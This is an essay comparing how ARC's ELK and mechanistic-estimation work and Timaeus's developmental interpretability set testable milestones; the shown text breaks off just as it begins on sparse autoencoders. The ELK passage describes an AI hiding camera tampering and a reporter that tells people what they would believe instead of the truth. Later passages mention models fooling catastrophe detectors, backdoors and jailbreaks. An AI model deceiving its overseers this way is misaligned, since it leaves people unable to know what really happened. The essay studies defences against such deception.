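*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show for a proposed series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

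Some actions leave the camera showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor can predict that video correctly only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering, so the information is inside the network. The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal values.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and its tricks are obvious enough for people to say with confidence what happened. The reporter learns to match their answers, and the builder hopes it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does things that people cannot understand.

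The breaker now invents a world with just enough detail to test this. Suppose the predictor uses a Bayes net, a web of facts linked by probabilities, and people reason with a different one. At least two reporters would then answer every training question correctly. A "direct translator" finds the diamond's location in the predictor's net and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. On easy cases people are right, so the two agree. When people can't see the tampering, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

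The breaker only has to show that nothing in the proposal prevents training from producing the human simulator. If people ever mislabel an example, training would favour the simulator, because it copies the mistake. The builder may reply that the imagined world is impossible, or that training would find the translator. It isn't enough for the builder to say that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, since Christiano and his co-authors see no reason why that should make a reporter more honest. The builder has no good reply here and must propose something else.

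In the next proposal, a person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other people, and then supplies the true answers. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning possible with human concepts. So the builder uses AI assistants to teach people new concepts. The breaker answers that gradient descent may pick up knowledge far more efficiently than people can be taught it, so the strategy would take too many resources. Finally, people could adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues were left with the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, which they call ontology identification.

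### Killing algorithms and sparing the agenda

This test has two parts of a usable criterion, a threshold and an immediate consequence, but it has no date, and the judge is usually the person who proposed the algorithm. ARC partly made up for that by offering prizes for outside proposals. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers are hard to predict. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that a bad reporter could pass by using the predictor's internal values as a source of random numbers and picking any story that fits the video. ARC had listed that counterexample before it judged the entries, so the best proposals of this type received only an honourable mention.

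An algorithm could work on every AI system ever built and still fail the test, because the breaker may use a hypothetical world that never comes about. A failure is strong evidence that the algorithm does not work in the worst case, but much weaker evidence that it would not work in practice. Passing would be impressive only if people had tried hard to break the algorithm.

The method has no criterion for abandoning the agenda. If every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano tries to invent a new one, looks for contradictions in the failure stories, or adds an assumption about the world that rules them out. If that doesn't work, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment may be impossible, which he also counts as a victory. This has some merit, since a proof of impossibility would be valuable, but a method that counts either outcome as success needs some other way to tell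 whether it is making progress.

Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He and his co-authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it hard. Reaching that milestone would not have been very informative, because both sound and unsound approaches could do so, but missing it would have suggested that theoretical work was making no progress.

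### The plan of December 2022

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) set out a plan for the reporter problem. The plan was to explain why a model behaves as it does, for instance why it often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. The explanation could be as large as the model and meaningless to a human reader, as long as a computer could use it to tell a real face from a tampered camera.

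The plan had three parts:

- **Define** what an explanation is. ARC wanted a formal version of what mathematicians call a heuristic argument, which reasons from the structure of a problem but may assume, for example, that two quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.
- **Find** explanations specific enough to be useful for important behaviours.
- **Check** whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of the explanation, or for some other reason.

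ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. It called finding explanations the main technical risk because it had no simple argument that this was feasible, but it planned to spend only about 30% of its research effort on it.

This order looks backwards, because work on the other parts may be wasted if the riskiest part fails. ARC answered that the search for explanations would be much easier to discuss once it had a definition. It also thought a definition would be worth having anyway, because it would give interpretability researchers a precise goal and a way to measure how close they were. If explanations were impossible to find even with a definition, interpretability in general would be in trouble, which would be useful to know.

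The two parts that ARC expected to go well fared little better than the risky one. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, judged that its attempts at a formal language for heuristic arguments had not got very far, and by 2025 ARC had deprioritized the full project without abandoning it. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher speaking for himself writes that nobody has turned the hope behind the check, by then called mechanistic anomaly detection, into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He also says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding and using structure in a network.

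ARC did not say in 2022 how much progress would be "significant", or what it would do if progress was slower. It had said that it should change how it worked, and probably move towards experiments, if a decisive solution to alignment was "clearly impossible". Slow progress would not show that, so it could not have triggered the condition.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out. The paper starts from a simple safety plan in which developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, search for inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the model to stop producing them. To do this, they need to know how likely a catastrophe is on a given range of inputs. Running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes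 is hopeless if they are very rare.

ARC's alternative is to work the probability out from the structure of the network. Suppose that the detector fires only if three separate conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The chance of all three together is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding even one such case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Seeing each of the three conditions about once takes only about a million runs apiece, or about 3 million in total, but this gives a crude estimate of each probability. Estimating each one to within about 10% would take roughly 100 million runs, or 300 million in total, which is still far fewer than the 10²⁰ that direct sampling would need for similar precision.

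The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, for example because a model brings about all three whenever it detects an opportunity, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimator therefore has to use the network's structure to determine whether the conditions are independent.

ARC needed a standard for saying that such an estimator is good enough, and it took random sampling as the standard. Write Time(M) for the time that one run of the network M takes. Averaging the outputs of N random runs takes N × Time(M), and the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Setting N = 1/ε², where ε is a chosen tolerance, gives

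time = Time(M) ÷ ε²

expected squared error = ε² × variance

With ε = 0.01, for example, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 about 49% of the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is about 0.25, so the typical error is about half a percentage point, small enough to distinguish 49% from 50%.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that reading a network's structure can always do at least this well. In full, it claims that for every architecture (the network's design before anyone sets its adjustable numbers) there is an estimator such that, whatever the numbers are, a suitable explanation exists. The explanation must be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own size. Given the network, the explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

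- It runs in time of order Time(M)/ε².
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from structure and does not generalise from examples.

In this version, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the network's input in two. One part, the context, varies at random, and the same explanation has to work for all contexts. The error condition then applies on average over contexts, with the variance averaged in the same way. An explanation of that limited length cannot list the answers for an enormous number of contexts, so it has to contain something that helps to work them out.

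An explanation is useless for safety if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which a separate algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, in time comparable to the training itself. If the two took equally long, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### What counts as mechanistic

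ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n yes-or-no inputs suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network returns 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n, because nothing it has found in the network's structure suggests that the other inputs give the same result. If the network does always return 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may answer 1 only when it has that explanation.

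The rule is meant to deal with models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so it makes sense even though it seems perverse at first. For such a model, the tested inputs do not represent the rest.

An estimator under this handicap might still keep up with sampling because an explanation can point out why a first estimate is wrong. Suppose a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs looks as if its average output should be 0.5, but the real average is 0.49, a gap too large to be chance. One possible reason is that parts of the circuit share inputs. In the formula "(A and B) and (B and C)", for example, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives a one in 16 chance that the whole formula is true. The real chance is one in 8, because B appears in both brackets. An explanation can point out this shared input.

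Alternatively, only the first 10 inputs may matter, and the output may be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The explanation can still include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, which lets the estimator find the exact answer in 1,024 runs. A sampler would typically still be off by half a percentage point after 10,000 runs.

This case also shows why the principle is limited to matching sampling. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. The improvement is modest, and insight couldn't increase it much, because the remaining outputs have no pattern to find. ARC expects far bigger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, and hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will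 easily beat it on those.

ARC prefers this goal because it previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress on mechanistic estimates or deciding when a method was good enough. Now anyone can run the baseline, and a researcher can check a method against it by experiment or by proof. The goal is also closer to an application, since a developer would want to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. However, outsiders can check only two of the three conditions, time and error. ARC decides whether a method is mechanistic. It concedes that its statement of the goal is not fully formal, but thinks its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide the work.

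### Which cases ARC has solved

The principle covers every architecture, and ARC is working through particular ones. By late 2025 it had made the progress shown here.

| Problem | State in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| The share of a sphere that lies on the chosen side of many random flat cuts | Solved, in theory and in practice |
| Two related problems: how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random matrix of +1s and −1s | Solved by a generalised version of the same method |
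| Average output of a wide network with random, untrained numbers | Experiments matched sampling, and ARC had a proof sketch |
| Average output of a two-layer network with a trained second layer | Substantial progress, no full solution |
| Random recurrent networks, which reuse the same numbers at every step | Unsolved, and probably much harder |

The Alignment Research Center's paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has since described the result on random networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic type of neural network made of successive layers.) For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice, and it never runs the network. Instead, it calculates how each layer changes the known statistics of the random inputs. These statistics, called cumulants, include averages, variances, covariances and correlations among three or more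 values. With more computation, the estimator can track higher-order cumulants. For a network 1,000 units wide, computation equal to 10 million runs lets it track correlations between pairs of values, and 10 billion runs extends this to triples.

These are real successes, but mostly on the easy side of the problem. A network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so the explanation can be blank. The two-layer case was ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network. There the low-order statistics that work for random networks may not be the important ones, so the estimator needs advice about what training has put into the network. ARC planned to collect that advice during training but had not finished the calculation that turns it into an estimate.

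### The no-coincidence conjecture

Sampling can measure a network's behaviour even if that behaviour has no explanation, but a mechanistic estimator relies entirely on explanations. If some networks behaved in a striking way for no reason, sampling would outperform the estimator on them. ARC's programme therefore depends on the belief that such cases do not occur, which it calls the no-coincidence principle. The strong form of the principle is that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact.

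ARC's 2026 account illustrates the conjecture with reversible circuits. A reversible circuit on N bits shuffles the 2ᴺ possible inputs. Three bits allow 8 inputs and 40,320 different shuffles, only one of which leaves every input unchanged, and the number of shuffles grows very quickly with more bits. Under the conjecture, if a random-looking circuit leaves every input unchanged, this cannot be luck, and something about how its gates fit together must explain it. The conjecture also implies that pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, cannot run out for no reason, and that a network's average output cannot lie many standard deviations from the estimate without some structure to explain it.

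The history of mathematics offers evidence for the conjecture, since people have usually found reasons for surprising patterns. Matolcsi found it only somewhat plausible. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to saying that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

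The no-coincidence conjecture is a poor target for counterexamples because a pattern with no known explanation may always have one that mathematicians haven't found yet. Refuting the conjecture outright would mean proving that a certain pattern has no short explanation, which requires the formal definition of an explanation that ARC set out to produce in 2022. Christiano's original test could rule out an algorithm with one plausible story of how it fails, but the conjecture underlying his later work can only lose support gradually, as people fail to explain patterns they should be able to explain.

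### Why Matolcsi lost confidence

Matolcsi volunteered at ARC to write up its plans, but he could never present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano. He left in January 2025, very sceptical that the plans would work. ARC supported his decision to publish his objections and announced them on its own blog.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training text. The reasons for that lie in American history, and no analysis of the network will recover them, so an explanation has to take some facts as given. But if it can take any fact as given, it can include "this model behaves well when asked to", which assumes what needed checking. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept. He had also noticed that people at ARC tended to respond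 to hard questions by promising to deal with them once somebody had solved this problem.

A related problem was how to direct an automatic search for explanations. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewards deep explanations could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reached anything related to deception. Explanations would also have to cover things outside the network, such as the internet or the people it talks to. Finally, ARC planned to build explanations during training, so its approach might fail if a developer only adjusted a model trained years before.

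Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the agenda a probability of about 0%, whereas ARC's staff usually said 10–20%. His figure is hard to take literally, because he admitted that it might sound overconfident and explained that, with stakes this high, any larger number would have pushed him into staying. More usefully, he said what would change his mind. ARC was trying to explain tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as picking out the second-largest number in a list. If ARC produced one method that explained several networks doing different tasks, Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed and surprised". If it managed only one task, he would want to look at the details before changing his view much. As a critic, he had set a milestone before the result was known, and ARC's own staff had not written one as clear.

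### ARC's replies

An ARC researcher who answered Matolcsi in 2025 accepted much of this. He thought the best argument for the agenda rested on a more modest goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. He also said ARC's top priority should be finding concrete points of disagreement and testing them. He first hoped to leave the "Barack Obama" problem for later. After more discussion he decided that Matolcsi was basically right, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data, and that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

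Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to run ARC, which had by then taken a bolder position. ARC had earlier been willing to take some purely computational facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now holds that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation. An estimator should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about the outside world may be taken as given, preferably simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack." "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler that underlies it.

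He also thinks the problem of what to explain first has gone away. The plan is now to build a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps with typical questions about it. The estimator would work through any remaining unstructured detail as it spends more computing time. He conceded that ARC had done less work on separating facts about the world from the model's own reasoning, though he felt fairly good about that part. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond, and the exchange ended there.

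How convincing the replies are depends on results that do not exist yet. Their main advantage is that when a network only calculates, in a setting that people have fully specified, ARC can no longer blame a failure on the messiness of the world. Christiano described the new answers as less ambiguous and more falsifiable, which he thought would help ARC succeed or fail sooner.

### AlgZoo and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

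The simplest place to look for such a failure is AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks that ARC trained on algorithmic tasks and released for others to explain. According to a summary of the release, *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, the networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), and the largest that ARC's team believes it more or less fully understands has 32. GPT-3, the language model ARC used as an example in its 2022 plan, has 175 billion.

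An ARC researcher, answering a reader in 2026, said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He added that ARC would be prepared to give up any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training. This is a proper kill criterion for a method, because researchers can measure how both requirements rise across increasingly large networks, long before they reach the size of a commercial model. Failing it would not end the agenda, because ARC could look for another method. ARC's 2026 account comes closer to a kill criterion for the agenda. After admitting how little ARC understands about structure, the researcher writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag". He gives neither a number of failures nor a date.

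The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened part of its testing on random networks to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites people to improve on ARC's own algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes across the rounds after a warm-up. According to ARC's partner AIcrowd, a platform that runs machine-learning competitions, entrants receive a network's parameters and have to predict the average activity of each unit more accurately than a comparable amount of sampling would. AIcrowd calls trained networks the "ultimate goal" but says the challenge starts with random ones because they are tractable. It also reports that ARC's methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper, which matters because commercial language models have many layers.

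The contest has some of what ARC's earlier tests lacked. A program computes the scores, rivals have a reason to find flaws, and the organisers plan to freeze the rules before the last phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* says the organisers will rescore every earlier entry if they change how they count computation during Phase 1. One entrant published a record of 69 research directions he had closed, with the measurements that led him to close them.

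Scores alone cannot show that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is on the right track, because a clever sampling method might win. ARC therefore set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic ideas, judged at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or on finely tuned constants. This is reasonable for a group that wants to learn something, but it means that the independent part of the test covers speed and accuracy while ARC still decides what counts as understanding. Repeated wins on score by sampling-based entries would be a result worth taking seriously, but the rules do not specify what ARC would conclude from it.

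### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained his bet more openly than before. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants ARC to have a replacement ready. The plan mainly assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely.

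Overall, he puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Like Soares, he is reasoning about whether the work can succeed before a deadline.

Meeting ARC's goal would solve only part of the problem. Developers could use a method that matches sampling to estimate how often a catastrophe detector fires, but a sufficiently capable model might fool the detector. ARC's answer in 2025 was mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that look safe for an unusual reason, though this work is now a lower priority. The 2022 check therefore remains necessary, and ARC has postponed it until it understands why trained models perform well.

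Christiano calls the current bet specific and falsifiable. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, so it would most likely learn of a failure in 2027. He did not say what result would count as failure, but a poor result on the AlgZoo networks is an obvious candidate. These networks are small and only perform calculations, and before ARC released them, Matolcsi had said what success on networks like these would mean to him.

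## Timaeus's six-month test of developmental interpretability

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed studying how structure forms inside a neural network while it trains. They wrote in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) that after six months they should know whether the idea was viable. This deadline was about as short as Christiano's, but they set it at the start of their agenda. That October the work moved to Timaeus, a new research organisation with a team of four and a budget of $145,000.

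### Watching a network grow

Most interpretability researchers study networks that have finished training. Hoogland and colleagues wanted to study how a network's structure forms during training, much as developmental biologists explain an animal's body by following its growth from an embryo. Their working hypothesis was that a network acquires much of its structure in phase transitions, or sudden reorganisations. One of their examples was the formation of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and now reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. If enough structure forms this way, researchers can understand a network one transition at a time. In the best case, developers could stop training when they see a transition towards deception.

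The team used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to detect transitions. The theory covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A model's loss, its average error on its data, can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the parameters. Some low places are narrow pits where almost any step leads uphill, while others have wide, flat floors because many parameters can change there without affecting the output.

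The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures this difference. Around the trained weights is a region of settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at those weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and λ is the LLC. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region has a width proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is ¼. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters that all matter, λ is d/2, and redundant parameters lower it. The LLC is a measure of complexity, roughly half the effective number of parameters.

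Nobody can compute that volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ with this formula:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss near the trained weights − loss at the trained weights), with β = 1/log n

Here n is the number of data samples. The average is taken over a random walk that starts at the trained weights, stays close to them and spends more time where the loss is lower. In the two one-weight examples, the average loss along the walk exceeds the minimum by 1/(2nβ) and 1/(4nβ), so the formula gives the correct values, ½ and ¼. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000, so a loss gap of 0.01 gives an LLC of about 720.

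A theorem of Watanabe's connects the LLC to phase transitions. It concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates all of them as data arrive. To a good approximation, such a learner settles in the region with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 60. With 10,000 samples, A scores about 5,092 and B about 5,453, so the learner stays in A, the simpler region. With 100,000 samples, A scores about 50,115 and B about 49,691, so the learner moves to B. A rise in the LLC during training should therefore mean that the network has moved to a more complex solution, and a fall should mean that it has simplified, even if the loss barely changes.

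Real networks learn by gradient descent rather than by Bayesian updating. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that the transitions seen in training are not the same thing as Bayesian transitions in Watanabe's sense, but conjectured that most training transitions are also Bayesian ones.

### What the team promised

Timaeus planned a set of "sanity checks" for the six months. The team would finish analysing a small artificial network called the toy model of superposition, then do the same for induction heads. Next, it would study a range of networks, from vision to code, that were already known to contain structure. For each one, it would look for transitions, sort the weights at each transition by the role they played, and compare the result with what interpretability researchers had found in the finished network.

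The post also contained a section on why the agenda might not work, which is more than most agendas offer. It lists four "Axes of Failure":

- **Too infrequent:** only a small fraction of the important structures form in transitions, and the rest appear gradually with no discrete marker.
- **Too frequent:** transitions happen almost constantly, and there is no good way to pick out the ones that matter.
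- **Too large:** many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to reinterpret the whole thing every time.
- **Too isolated:** the structures form in transitions, but nobody can fit them together into an account of the final model.

These are close to kill criteria, but none has a threshold. The team did not say how small a fraction would be too small, or how many transitions would be too many. It set a clear date and promised an extended update, but it would judge the results itself. Although it planned to submit papers to journals and conferences, referees decide whether a paper is sound, not whether the agenda is. The team also did not say what it would do after a bad result.

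Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, was more one-sided. The team planned to look for signals of "the presence or absence of phase transitions", which allows for a negative answer. But the team wrote in the summary that it expected to have enough evidence in six months "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". The proposal does not describe what evidence would show that the program isn't viable.

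### The verdict of February 2024

Timaeus reported in *Timaeus's First Four Months* that it was "substantially more confident" in developmental interpretability and had validated the agenda's basic premises. The results came from four kinds of network.

| Network | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, which can only compute straight-line relationships | Up to 100 million parameters | LLC estimates were accurate |
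| Toy model of superposition | Tiny | The LLC detected transitions |
| Transformer trained on linear regression | 50,000 parameters | Learning went through distinct stages |
| Language transformer | 3 million parameters | Learning went through distinct stages, some hidden from the loss |

The toy model compresses a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied the case where that layer has only two dimensions. The network represents features as the corners of regular polygons, and during training it moves from one arrangement to another with lower loss and higher complexity. This case is simple enough that they could work out the arrangements mathematically and compare them with what the network did.

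The two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were a more realistic test of whether anything similar happens. Both had to learn in context, which means using information in their input to improve their predictions. The regression model saw example pairs of inputs and outputs produced by a hidden rule and had to predict the next output. The language model learned from ordinary text. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (Hoogland, 2024) reports that in-context learning emerges in discrete stages, which researchers can discover from the geometry of the loss. The language model went through five stages, learning early on which words tend to follow which and later forming induction heads. In some stages the loss hardly changed while the LLC fell substantially.

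Contrary to the original picture, the stages were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so Timaeus called them "developmental stages" instead of transitions.

### Could the answer have been no?

The test on deep linear networks could have failed, because theory gives the exact LLC for these networks and a bad estimator would not have matched it. But the test checked only the estimator, and an accurate estimator could still have shown that networks learn gradually.

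The toy model was a much safer test because, when the team published its plan in July 2023, it had already reported preliminary results on this model and said it had verified the link between the two kinds of transition there by hand. Both the toy model and induction heads had inspired the agenda because other researchers had seen sudden changes in them. Finding transitions in networks chosen for having them is little evidence of how common transitions are elsewhere.

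That is a serious gap, because "too infrequent" is a claim about a proportion. Testing it would have required counting the important structures in a network and finding out how many formed in transitions. For example, the team could have listed 20 abilities in a model nobody had studied and recorded when each one appeared. If transitions took up a fifth of the training run, about four of the 20 would appear during them by chance, and ten or more would do so only about once in 400 tries. The axis would have been a real criterion if Timaeus had promised to look for another organising principle when fewer than ten appeared during transitions. Timaeus wrote that it now expected "enough important structure" to form in discrete stages, but did not say how much is enough.

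There is a reasonable case for the change of name. The failure condition described structure that appears gradually "with no particular discrete marker", and a slow stage with a clear boundary in the LLC has such a marker. The theory also had no set number of training steps for a transition. But the team adopted the looser meaning after seeing the data, and almost any training curve has bends that could serve as boundaries. The result is still informative because the boundaries lined up with changes in what the models could do.

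Slow stages also weaken one argument for the agenda's relevance to safety. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had commented on the original post that gradual changes give people plenty of warning, and that extrapolation fails when changes are sudden. If a stage unfolds slowly, it is dangerous mainly because it doesn't show up in the loss.

The February report included no vision model results, did not describe sorting the weights by role, and barely addressed whether transitions were too large or too isolated. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) later partly addressed the question of size by measuring the LLC of individual components in a two-layer transformer and following them as they took on separate roles.

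The six months were a reasonable check that the tools worked and that the hypothesis was not obviously wrong, but an agenda that would fail at the scale of commercial models could easily have passed.

### Skalse's criticism

Three months before the verdict, Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had worked on why neural networks generalise, attacked the theory itself. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) he argued that it does not explain why networks trained on limited data do well on new data. His example is a model with 15 parameters:

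f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the only data point is x = 1, f(x) = 1, then the functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit. Most people would call the constant simpler, but it uses five parameters multiplied together, while x⁴ uses only one and leaves the others freer to vary. According to Skalse, the theory therefore favours x⁴. The LLC's measure of complexity depends on how a model is built, and it matches human ideas of simplicity only if the model is built the right way. Skalse also objected that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where older theory already explains why models generalise.

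Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who originated developmental interpretability, was unsure about the example but agreed that such a model could exist. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some writing about the theory had misled readers. He said that experiments would have to settle how well the infinite-data approximation holds, and that it had worked surprisingly well on small samples in the toy model. Hoogland replied that the polynomial has the same redundancies everywhere, whereas a neural network has extra ones wherever it computes something simple.

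The dispute did little to undermine the six-month test, because Murfet said that singular learning theory's value for now lay in understanding phase transitions, and Skalse agreed that it would probably help there. Murfet's concession matters more for Timaeus's later work. In 2024 Timaeus's *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked donors for $670,000 to study, among other things, how safety training carries over to new situations. It described singular learning theory as "a theory of generalization". That is true of Bayesian learners, but Murfet had left open whether it holds usefully for commercial language models. A later critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that in networks with very many parameters the approximation's errors at finite data could be enormous.

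### Dated goals after 2024

After declaring the agenda viable, Timaeus set deadlines for particular pieces of work. Its reports and proposals from 2024 and early 2025 make it possible to compare those deadlines with what happened.

| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model | End of 2024 | Beaten: the LLC tools reached models with billions of parameters by early 2025 |
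| Have some idea whether automated discovery of circuits is feasible | Mid-2024 | In early 2025 Timaeus still expected new techniques that year |
| Use the LLC to tell memorised test answers from real ability | April 2025 | Unpublished, though some ideas went into a later paper |
| Study why safety training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | May 2025 | A position paper, then applied work that continues |
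| Detect backdoors, behaviours planted to appear on a trigger | May 2025 | Not built, but others succeeded with a related method |
| Explain jailbreaks that use many examples in one prompt | Early 2025 | Not done |

The first row is the most informative. Nobody knew whether the random walk would need too many steps to be practical in a large model, and Timaeus found that a few hundred samples were often enough. The misses in the lower rows are weaker evidence about the theory. Timaeus received $80,680 of the $670,000, and Hoogland wrote in the project's final update in August 2026 that the team had not attempted all the projects because of the shortfall and changing priorities.

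Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI and was a donor and informal adviser to Timaeus, wrote in 2024 that he was somewhat sceptical of elegant theories of this kind because he had seen others explain little. He supported the team anyway, partly because he expected it to recognise a dead end eventually and move on. His trust in the researchers' character took the place of a kill criterion. That trust may well be justified, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

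In June 2026 the Timaeus team joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, now called Resolution. It pursues a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail". Singular learning theory is one of them, but the founders no longer expect it to be enough on its own. They think it might show when to intervene in training, while other methods would have to show what behaviour to aim for. The launch announcement does not name a result that would lead Resolution to drop the theory or move people to another bet.

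A month later, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution a $160 million grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on hiring success and the work's computing needs. In 2016, the same funder had at least told MIRI what kinds of progress it would want to see before renewing its grant.

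## Sparse autoencoders: a critic's scorecard and Google DeepMind's test against simple baselines

In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, in which it had invested heavily, after a much simpler method beat them in a test. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal values into parts that people may be able to name. A year earlier, an outside critic had written down what he thought Anthropic would and would not achieve with the technique, and had then scored the result.

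### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 entries. A single entry seldom has one meaning, and the same one might be high for both legal terms and DNA sequences. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at a time.

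A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate and much simpler network that tries to recover those directions. It works in two steps:

encoder: z = f(W₁x + b₁)

decoder: x̂ = W₂z + b₂

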